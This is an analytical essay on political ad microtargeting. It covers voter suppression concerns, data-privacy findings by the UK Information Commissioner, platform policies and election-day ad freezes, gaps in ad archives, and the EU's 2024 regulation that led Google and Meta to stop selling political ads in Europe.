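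Trump's 2020 campaign called the Channel 4 report "fake news". Its spokesman, Tim Murtaugh, told the *Herald* that every ad was meant to win supporters, but did not explain why a "Deterrence" category existed. Facebook replied that it now had an ads library and rules against voter suppression. Jamal Watkins of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, said that his group used similar data to encourage people to vote and never to identify people to discourage from voting. His objection applies to the list itself, whatever the campaign did with it. Nobody has produced evidence that the list helped Trump win.

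### Aiming false ads at likely believers

In autumn 2019, Facebook made clear that its outside fact-checkers would not review political ads for truthfulness. Critics thought this exemption was especially dangerous when combined with microtargeting. A campaign could choose people whose interests suggested they would believe a false claim, and the platform could then use its models to find those most likely to click. Yael Eisenstat, Facebook's former head of elections integrity, wrote in *I Worked on Political Ads at Facebook. They Profit By Manipulating Us* that the company profited partly by amplifying lies and selling dangerous targeting tools.

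More than 250 current employees agreed. In October 2019 they signed an internal letter, which soon leaked, arguing that the policy let politicians target people who trust what political figures post. They asked Facebook to hold political ads to the same standard as other ads and to restrict their targeting. Facebook replied that voters, not a private company, should judge what politicians say.

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain doubted that any policy would satisfy people. In The Atlantic's *Let Juries Review Facebook Ads*, Zittrain argued that the public does not agree on what it wants and does not trust anyone to provide it. (Meta has since ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, so the exemption no longer matters there.)

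British politicians had the same argument. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which regulates commercial ads, has not covered political ads since 1999, partly because the main parties could not agree on rules. The House of Lords committee report *Digital Technology and the Resurrection of Trust* (2020) recommended that the ASA and three other regulators work with the parties on a code against "fundamentally inaccurate" advertising during elections.

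Neither of the two largest parties supported regulation. The Conservatives told the committee that a free press should scrutinise claims, and Labour argued that political ads already faced stricter disclosure rules than commercial ones. Guy Parker, the ASA's chief executive, favoured regulation but warned that most disputed political claims are arguable rather than outright lies.

The public seems to have been less hesitant. The Coalition for Reform in Political Advertising, which wanted such rules, told the committee that 84% of people supported a legal requirement for factual claims in political ads to be accurate. In a survey by the fact-checking charity Full Fact about the 2019 general election, 76% agreed that false and dishonest claims were misleading voters.

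But the committee's own examples show that parties also make false claims without narrow targeting. In 2019 both main parties published estimates of what their own and each other's policies would cost or save, which the committee called "largely meaningless". The parties repeated these estimates in online ads and got them into sympathetic national newspapers. They did so even though millions of people could see and answer the claims, which counts against Weintraub's argument that a wider audience would make campaigns more honest.

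Weintraub called microtargeting a potent weapon for disinformation in 2016. Baiocco (2021), in *The Truth About Microtargeting And Political Speech*, replied that foreign groups had mainly used ordinary posts, which a limit on ads would not stop, and that foreign-funded political ads were already illegal. But ads did let the Russian operation choose users by their interest in the civil rights movement. Foreign disinformation would continue without microtargeting, but it would be harder to find people who might believe it.

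### Ignoring everyone else

Campaigns save money by not contacting some voters. A voter with a low turnout score may hear from no candidate, have less reason to vote, and then look even less worth contacting at the next election. In *Democracy disrupted?* (2018), the UK Information Commissioner warned that "information asymmetry" was beginning to emerge between groups of voters, with some receiving information that others did not.

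The categories in the Trump database fit this description. Besides "Deterrence" and "Persuasion", they included "Disengaged Clinton" and "Disengaged Trump" for supporters who were unlikely to vote, and "Deadbeats" for apathetic people with no clear preference. In Allcott and colleagues' study, independents and undecided voters also saw fewer political ads than other people.

These people may lose little by missing the ads, since removing ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge or turnout in the same study. But voter scores also guide door-knocking, phone calls and perhaps which policies a candidate emphasises. An experiment on one election could not measure how years of neglect by every campaign affect people.

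Trump's data operation concentrated on 16 states because of the Electoral College, which makes votes elsewhere almost irrelevant to the result, rather than because of microtargeting. A campaign that could only buy television ads would have done much the same. Within those states, better data can also lead a campaign to people it used to overlook, as when Catalist's clients shifted their attention to Democrats who seldom voted.

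### Using personal data without real consent

This objection has the best evidence, because a regulator with legal powers investigated it. The ICO opened its inquiry in May 2017 and questioned the 11 parties with seats in the House of Commons. In July 2018 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said in an ICO statement that "the average voter has little idea of what is going on behind the scenes".

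The three main parties all used software to guess people's ethnicity and age from their names, and used the guesses to decide who received certain messages. Labour told the ICO that it had used data from Emma's Diary, an advice service for pregnant women. The parties' privacy notices did not explain all this, were often hard to find and mostly addressed supporters, although the parties held data on almost everyone. The parties also did not properly understand the legal basis for uploading voters' contact details to Facebook to build custom audiences.

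The ICO rejected some parties' assumption that a guess about someone's ethnicity was not personal data because it was not a fact. A guess becomes personal data once a party attaches it to a named person, and a guess about ethnicity is likely to need the extra protection that the law gives to sensitive information. If the guess is wrong, the party may also be breaking the rule that personal data must be accurate. In its 2019 report on disinformation, the House of Commons committee on digital, culture, media and sport agreed that the law should protect inferences about people as well as facts.

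The parties said that contacting the entire electorate to explain how they used its data would take too many resources. The ICO recognised the difficulty and suggested putting a link on polling cards. It also accepted that parties need to communicate with voters, and that British law gives them the electoral register for this purpose. It wanted openness, and called for an "ethical pause" and a legally binding code of practice. In 2020 the Lords committee also asked the government to give the Commissioner's guidance legal force.

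The ICO concluded that Facebook users could not understand how or why a political party might target them, and fined the company £500,000, then the maximum, over its handling of personal data. Maastricht University's *ICO's report updates investigation into the use of data analytics* quotes the Commissioner as saying that players across the industry had shown "a disturbing disregard for voters' personal privacy".

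The privacy objection does not depend on whether the ads worked. In November 2018 the ICO wrote that nobody might ever know whether targeting had influenced votes in the EU referendum or US elections, but that campaigns and companies had certainly compromised people's privacy rights. The objection has less legal force in the United States, where voter files are widely available and privacy law is weaker, but the 2020 Pew survey showed that American opinion was no more favourable.

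The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body, surveyed the public about online targeting. Its chair, Roger Taylor, told the Lords committee that more people worried about the misuse of political advertising than of commercial advertising. Taylor thought this partly reflected how little people trust politics in general, so it may not be a judgement on microtargeting itself.

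### The case for microtargeting

Microtargeting lets a campaign reach a small group cheaply. Suppose a council candidate in a city with 200,000 adults wants to tell the 2,000 who speak Vietnamese about a translation service. At the presidential price of $25.10 per thousand impressions, showing each of them the ad once would cost about $50. Showing it once to every adult in the city would cost about $5,000, and 99% of them would have no use for it. Targeting would still be far cheaper even if the narrow audience cost several times as much per impression.

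The Washington Examiner reported that when a columnist defended microtargeting as cost-effective, Weintraub replied, "You know what else is cost-effective? Child labor." This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks low cost excuses a harm, but low cost still has value. Weintraub's own proposal would have kept some of the savings. For example, a candidate for Houston's city council could still have targeted a single council district, but not a group of people scattered across it.

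Defenders also argued that restrictions would protect established politicians. Sanchez (2019), in *Paid Political Ads Are Not the Problem. Our Perceptions Are*, quotes the political journalist Ryan Grim, who called Twitter's ban "a huge blow to progressives, and a boon to big-money candidates". Outsiders use social media to build an organisation, while a well-funded candidate can switch to television. Sanders, who relied on small donors, was one of the biggest spenders on Facebook in 2019, which fits this argument. But Trump was the other big spender, and cheap access does not make the contest equal, because rich campaigns gain more from testing and can buy far more impressions.

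Targeted ads can also be more relevant. A tenant may prefer an ad about rents, and learn more from it, than one about farm subsidies. Sharpe would have allowed targeting by age, gender and location. A candidate could then reach young people in a city with high rents, but could not target tenants specifically. The disagreement is about how much extra relevance justifies using more personal data.

According to the *Washington Examiner*, supporters praised microtargeting for letting campaigns reach minority groups that mass advertising ignores. The same data could help a campaign discourage Black people from voting or help the NAACP encourage them to vote, and a ban on targeting them would stop both. It is harder to show that the encouragement works, since Acronym's eight months of ads barely raised turnout even among people who leaned towards Joe Biden. Such small effects weaken critics' claims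 about stolen elections, but defenders who cite them to argue that ads are harmless cannot also argue that ads bring large numbers of neglected voters to the polls.

The free-speech case was partly about political ads in general. Brookings' *Twitter’s ban on political advertisements hurts our democracy* predicted "dire consequences" from the ban. The New York Times' *Four Ways to Fix Social Media’s Political Ads Problem* (2019) pointed out that Twitter would let oil companies advertise fossil fuels but stop environmental groups from buying ads for a carbon tax. If Trump made a false claim in a tweet, an opponent could not buy an ad on Twitter to correct it. A ban on political ads can therefore suppress the counterspeech that Weintraub wanted to protect.

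Weintraub shared this concern, writing "I favor more political speech, not less", and wanted to limit only the choice of audience. Baiocco, who wrote for the Institute for Free Speech, a group that opposes limits on political speech, argued that even a law limiting only that choice would be unconstitutional and would make it harder for Americans to talk to each other. But Weintraub had asked companies to change their rules voluntarily, and the First Amendment restricts the government, not Facebook. Still, a small campaign that can no longer afford to reach its audience loses the same opportunity to speak, whether a law or a company's policy is responsible.

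## Limits on targeting and public records of ads

Congress has never limited how campaigns target ads online, so the platforms set the rules in the United States. The European Union passed a law limiting such targeting, and Google and Meta stopped selling political ads there before it took full effect.

### Three platforms, three policies

Jack Dorsey announced on 30 October 2019 that Twitter would ban political ads, arguing that politicians should have to earn an audience instead of buying one. He first said that the ban would include ads about political issues, but Bennett and Lyon note that Twitter later allowed those. Twitter gave up little revenue, since it had sold less than $3 million of political ads in the 2018 midterms. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X, and let American political ads return in August 2023.

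Three weeks after Dorsey's announcement, Google's *An update on our political ads policy* limited the targeting of election ads to age, gender and postal code, along with the subject of the page or video where the ad appeared. Until then, verified American advertisers could also target people by public voter records and by whether they leaned left, right or neither. Google wanted election ads to be "more widely seen and available for public discussion", as they are on television and radio. It enforced the rule in Britain within a week, in time for the December general election, and worldwide by January 2020. The rule has lasted through four US federal elections.

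In January 2020 Facebook decided not to limit the targeting of political ads, though it had seemed likely to follow Google. Axios' *Google changes to political ad policy to limit targeting* (2019) quoted one of Facebook's vice-presidents, Carolyn Everson, as saying that the company had not ruled out any change, including changes to targeting. Rob Leathern, who managed Facebook's political ad products, said that non-profits and campaigns from both parties had stressed how much they needed targeting tools to reach people. He also argued that governments should set the rules.

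Leathern added that over 85% of presidential candidates' spending on Facebook went on ads aimed at audiences of more than 250,000 people. That figure measures money, so it provides little information about low-budget ads. A thousand ads at $50 each would account for only 5% of a $1 million budget.

Facebook instead let users choose to see fewer political ads, and from the summer of 2020 Americans could turn them off. This spares people ads they dislike, but it does not address Ellen Weintraub's concern about counterspeech, because someone who turns off political ads cannot answer the ones their neighbours still see.

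Facebook's policy has mostly survived as well, apart from the explicitly political interest categories that it withdrew in 2022.

### Freezes around election day

Facebook was more willing to limit when campaigns could advertise. Illuminating's *Facebook's election advertising restrictions* (2020) describes two steps Facebook took that year. From 27 October to 3 November, it accepted no new political ads, so that the public could scrutinise those already running. On 4 November, it suspended all political ads in the United States to reduce confusion after the vote. It told advertisers to expect a pause of about a week, but the suspension lasted until March 2021, with an exception for Georgia's Senate run-offs.

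The freeze on new ads has returned at every federal general election since. In 2024, Meta extended it for several days after the vote (*Upcoming 2024 restriction period for US ads*, 2024). Google stopped ads about US elections when the last polls closed and allowed them again on 11 November (*Update to Political Content policy (November 2024)*, 2024).

Meta kept its freeze on new political ads for the 2026 midterms because, it said, there may not be enough time in the final days to contest new claims (Meta, 2026). The freeze ran from 27 October to 3 November (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta outlines political ad restrictions*). An ad could continue only if it had received at least one impression beforehand. Advertisers could pause and restart these ads and change their bid, budget and end date, but not their content, targeting, placement or optimisation. Greenwood (2026) warned in *Meta Is Freezing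 Political Ads Before Election Day. Here’s What to Know* that Meta could take up to 24 hours to record an impression, so an ad launched the day before the freeze might miss the deadline.

A well-organised campaign can work around much of this. Allcott and colleagues estimated a price of about 2.5 cents per impression, so a campaign could in principle qualify 1,000 variants, with one impression each, for about $25. During the freeze, it could still pause the weak ones and spend more on the strong ones. It could also show a new claim to a few people on 24 October, pause the ad, and restart it with a large budget on 2 November. Opponents would have a week to find the ad in the Ad Library, but only if they knew to look for it.

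The freeze also makes it harder for candidates to answer attacks. A candidate accused of corruption in a television ad on 29 October cannot buy a new Facebook ad to reply, and has to rely on unpaid posts or other media.

### What ad archives record and omit

In 2020, an entry in Facebook's Ad Library showed the ad, its dates and the name of whoever had declared they paid for it. It gave ranges for spending and impressions, and broke down the viewers by age, gender and location. It did not show the audience the advertiser had chosen.

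This made the figures on viewers hard to interpret. Suppose 90% of an ad's viewers were women over 55. The campaign might have selected older women as its audience, uploaded a list that consisted mostly of them, or targeted every adult in the state and left Facebook's delivery system to show the ad mostly to older women.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, studied political ads on Facebook during Poland's 2019 elections. Volunteers installed a browser plug-in that collected the political ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they saw them. Using this data and Facebook's Ad Library, the project compared the parties' spending and the topics of their ads, and found little sign of narrow targeting. But Facebook's explanations gave only part of an advertiser's targeting and did not include how its models had selected among the people eligible to see an ad, so the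 project could not determine how much Facebook, rather than the advertisers, had decided who saw the ads.

An archive of political ads also depends on the platform recognising them. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022), by Victor Le Pochat, Laura Edelson and colleagues, tested how well Facebook identified political ads that advertisers had not declared as political. Worldwide, Facebook missed 61% more political ads than it caught, and 55% of the ads it caught in the United States were not political.

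The biggest improvement came in May 2022, when, according to *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025), Meta began to publish targeting information for political ads that had run since August 2020. This lets researchers check how narrowly campaigns target their ads. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025) reports that, across more than 113 elections worldwide, the median share of an election's ad budget spent on ads with three or more targeting criteria was only about 7%. Advertisers most often used a single criterion, usually location.

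The number of criteria is only a rough guide to how narrow an audience is, because a list of 500 named people could count as one criterion. The United States may also be unusual, because most of the political ads in Allcott and colleagues' control group were targeted using lists.

Meta's archive still does not show who was on an uploaded list or which objective the advertiser chose. Finding out who placed an ad can also take a lot of work. For their study of the 2024 European elections, Bär and colleagues had to match ads to 968 candidates and 453 parties by page and sponsor names, then check the matches by hand. Meta gave them exact figures for unique views but only ranges for impressions.

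Spending ranges are a particular problem for large campaigns. *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025) explains that the highest range for ads in Hungary starts at about €2,600 and has no upper limit, so anyone who adds up spending on a series of expensive ads can only give a minimum. Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement Gap*, found other omissions when they followed Hungarian ads this year. They could not tell when Meta had classed an ad as political, who ran the pages behind the ads, or whether viewers had seen a label for AI-generated content. They also could not always tell whether Meta had removed an ad or the advertiser had stopped paying for it.

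In the United States, Meta's archive held more than 18 million entries by February 2026, and the company keeps each one for seven years. The archive also records when advertisers disclose that they used AI, as Meta requires in some cases. Google's archive shows who paid for an election ad, how much they spent, how they targeted it and how many people saw it. In Europe, Google deleted seven years of political ad records when it left the political ad market, according to AlgoSoc.

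### The European Union's law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It defines targeting and ad delivery separately and restricts both. Its preamble recognises that delivery algorithms can have effects that an ad's sponsor did not intend, as Ali and colleagues also found in their experiments.

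Every political ad must carry a label that identifies it as political and names its sponsor. The label must also show which election or law the ad concerns, where relevant, and whether targeting or delivery techniques were used. A longer transparency notice shows how much was spent, whether the money came from public or private sources and from inside or outside the EU, and, where feasible, how many views the ad received.

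If an ad relies on personal data, people must also be able to find out which groups it was aimed at, what kinds of data the advertiser or platform used, and whether an AI system helped to target or deliver it. Whoever controls the data must publish the results of a yearly assessment of the risks to people's rights.

Advertisers and platforms can use personal data to target or deliver a political ad online only under three conditions:

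1. The organisation in charge of the data collected it from the person concerned.
2. That person gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. Nobody uses sensitive data to profile people. EU law counts political opinions, ethnic origin, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation among the sensitive categories.

Together these limits rule out most of what an American campaign does with a voter file. A party could not target ads with consumer data from a broker, because the party did not collect that data from the voters themselves. It almost certainly could not use support scores either, even with consent, because they estimate people's political opinions.

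The conditions also make it hard for a platform to use its estimated action rate. A model that predicts who will click on a Green Party ad will probably learn from the political pages that people follow, which reveal their opinions. The safest way to comply would be to deliver political ads without any personal data. For those ads, this would end the kind of optimisation that Ali and colleagues wanted platforms to switch off.

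A person who refuses consent must still be able to use the service, without political ads. Nobody may use the data of people they know with reasonable certainty to be at least a year below the voting age. Foreign sponsors generally cannot buy ads about an election in the three months before it. Parties can still send newsletters to their members and subscribers, as long as they do not use personal data to choose who receives which message.

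The law also calls for a single public repository of online political ads, which would keep each ad for seven years after it last appeared. A platform that removes an ad for breaking the rules must keep the information about that ad available, which would prevent gaps like the one Google left.

In *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, the European Commission announced a pilot version of the repository on 12 October 2026, a year after the rules took full effect, but gave no date for the first full version. The repository will hold information on who paid for each ad, how much they spent, where the money came from, and whether personal data was used to target or deliver the ad.

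In the meantime, the public depends on advertisers to report their own ads. AlgoSoc examined disclosures for 65 campaigns in the Dutch election of October 2025, which advertisers had submitted to a media industry website and elsewhere. Only 43 listed the media channels used. The three largest of the other 22 campaigns had spent over €3.2 million between them. Most disclosures also lacked the targeting details that the law requires.

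### Why Google and Meta left

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU. Kroeber-Riel (2024), in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, gave three main reasons. The definition of political advertising was so broad that Google could not reliably identify every ad it covered. No reliable source listed all the local elections in 27 countries. And the technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline.

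Meta followed in July 2025, complaining that it would have to rebuild its product with no guarantee that regulators would accept the result. It also described the limits on personal data as a threat to personalised advertising. Google completed its withdrawal on 22 September 2025 and Meta on 6 October.

The Commission has dealt with some of these complaints. It set up a portal where governments list their election dates, and in July 2025 it published templates for the labels and notices. Its guidelines on what counts as a political ad came out only in October 2025, after Google had left, so Google was right to expect them late. But guidance could not have resolved Meta's objection to the limits on personal data, because the law itself sets those limits.

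*Political Advertising After the TTPA* (Sifaoui, 2025) suggests a deeper reason, which is that ad platforms evolved to predict results quickly and at scale, without keeping the records a regulator would need to trace why a particular person saw an ad. To comply, Google and Meta would have had to rebuild much of how their systems target ads and log what they do. This is plausible, but compliance may still have been possible, and the companies may have judged that political ads brought in too little money to justify the work.

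Platforms had also withdrawn from political advertising in other places with demanding rules. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (Dobber, Ó Fathaigh and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) describes how French election law led Twitter to ban campaign and issue ads in France. Google banned ads about matters of public debate there for two months in 2019. Google has since withdrawn, at least in part, from political advertising in Canada and Brazil.

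Liberties (2024), a civil liberties group that supports stricter rules on political ads, signed a joint statement criticising Google's decision, which the signatories feared would restrict political debate online.

### Who lost reach

Three weeks before an election, Denk, a Dutch party that mostly represents minority communities, lost one of its main ways to reach voters. Bloomberg Government's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025) reports that the party had used Facebook to target people interested in Arabic pop music, Turkish television dramas and couscous. Critics dislike this sort of targeting because those interests stand in for ethnicity, but it gave Denk a cheap way to find voters whom a national television ad would mostly miss.

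In eight of the ten EU countries that AlgoSoc examined, centre-left and centre-right parties accounted for at least half of digital political ad spending on Meta. These parties lost the most advertising, but they can switch to television and posters more easily than a small party like Denk can.

The imbalance was different in Hungary. Hunyadi and colleagues found that the government and its allies paid for nearly nine-tenths of political advertising on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025. An effective ban would have reduced their advertising more than the opposition's.

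Unpaid posts may also matter more once the ads are gone. AlgoSoc argues that this helps politicians who provoke people, since platforms tend to promote posts that get strong reactions. During the Dutch campaign, two members of parliament secretly ran the political Facebook page with the most engagement, a far-right page with racist AI-generated images. However, the page might have been just as popular if its rivals could still have bought ads.

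### Ads that ran despite the bans

Political advertising in the EU fell sharply but did not stop. Hunyadi and colleagues found in December 2025 that most of the major Hungarian advertisers had no active ads or had made them much less political. Others kept advertising, and some seemed to be testing the filters, for example by presenting a political message as a children's cartoon.

SEECheck's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* describes an analysis of 181 Facebook ads that 14 candidates from Hungary's ruling party placed in January 2026. Meta classified and removed 19 of them. The candidates avoided obvious party branding in the rest.

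Removing an ad often had little effect. Voltsichina and colleagues followed a Facebook page that nearly always replaced an ad within a day of its ending, usually with an identical video. Meta acted against individual ads and did not seem to connect them. Liberties' *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) reports the same pattern and adds that Hungary had no working authority to enforce the EU law during the official campaign.

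Cyprus held a parliamentary election in May 2026. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports on a study that searched the platforms' general ad libraries for the names of 753 candidates and their parties.

| Platform | Political ads found | What else the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least 2,457 | Removed fewer than 1% while they were running |
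| TikTok, which has banned political ads since 2019 | 887 | Made one removal in the first 220 days |
| Google | 15 | All came from one advertiser |

Many of the ads on Meta came from candidates' official accounts, so they should have been easy to find. One candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. When the researchers met Meta about the ads, 687 takedown notices appeared within 30 hours, which suggests that Meta could have identified many of the ads sooner. Google did better, which the researchers credited to its checks on advertisers' identities. But in Hungary, Google removed none of the 15 ads that monitors reported, according to Voltsichina and colleagues.

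Political ads that Meta fails to block are harder to study than political ads were before the ban, because Meta does not publish spending or targeting details for ads it has not classed as political (Liberties, 2026). Candidates who ignore the ban can therefore keep running ads that compliant candidates cannot, with less disclosure than before. But Hungary and Cyprus are small markets with their own languages, and Meta may enforce its ban better in Germany or France.

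### Bills in the United States

Representative Anna Eshoo, a Democrat from California, introduced the Banning Microtargeted Political Ads Act in May 2020. It would have stopped platforms from using demographic or behavioural data to target political ads. Campaigns could still have targeted a state, city or congressional district, or people who had agreed to receive targeted ads. The bill was stricter than Google's policy, which allows targeting by age and gender. David Cicilline's Protecting Democracy from Disinformation Act, also from 2020, was closer to Google's policy and would have allowed targeting by age, gender and location.

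Neither became law. Bills lapse when a two-year Congress ends, so Eshoo reintroduced the act in 2021, but it lapsed again in January 2023. Eshoo has since left Congress. A new version would also face a First Amendment challenge.

The Honest Ads Act, which senators from both parties have sponsored since 2017, would require large platforms to keep a public file of political ads, with a description of each ad's audience, but would not limit targeting. The House of Representatives passed these rules in 2019 and 2021 as part of a larger election bill, but the Senate did not. Meta and Google already publish much of this information voluntarily, so the act would mainly stop them from withdrawing it and require other large platforms to publish it too.

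Some states have gone further. Washington, for example, requires anyone who sells political ads to let the public inspect the details. Google has responded much as it did in Europe, by not accepting ads for state and local candidates in Washington or Maryland, or for local candidates in Idaho, Nevada and New Jersey.

### Which parts of the machinery each measure reaches

| Measure | Choice of audience | Delivery | Variants | Disclosure |
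|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's policy | Age, gender, place and context only | No stated limit | No limit | Public archive |
| Meta's policy in the US | Lists and lookalikes allowed | No stated limit | No limit | Public archive |
| Meta's election freeze | No changes for a week | Continues | No new ones for a week | No change |
| EU regulation | Three conditions on personal data | Same three conditions | No limit | Labels, notices and repository |
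| Eshoo's 2020 bill | Place, or people who agree | Possibly covered | No limit | Not its main purpose |

Google's policy stops campaigns from picking out individuals, but the platform still decides who within a broad audience sees an ad. Eshoo's bill might have restricted those decisions too, since its ban on using behavioural data to target ads could be read to include a platform's own predictions. The EU regulation covers them explicitly. However, nobody has seen how a large platform's delivery system would work under the EU rules, because the two companies that sold most of the political ads there stopped selling them instead of adapting.

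Of these measures, only Meta's limits the number of variants, and only during its freeze. A campaign that tests 50 headlines and shows everyone the winner raises few of the objections that critics made in 2019 and 2020. Tailoring raises more of them, but limits on targeting and delivery restrict it too, because it depends on choosing which voters see which variant.

Platforms disclose least about the decisions they make themselves. Even when outsiders know an advertiser's targeting choices, they can't see how the people who saw an ad differed from those who were eligible to see it. Ali and colleagues had to buy their own ads to measure that difference. If archives gave the age, gender and location of both groups, anyone could measure at least part of the difference for any campaign's ads.
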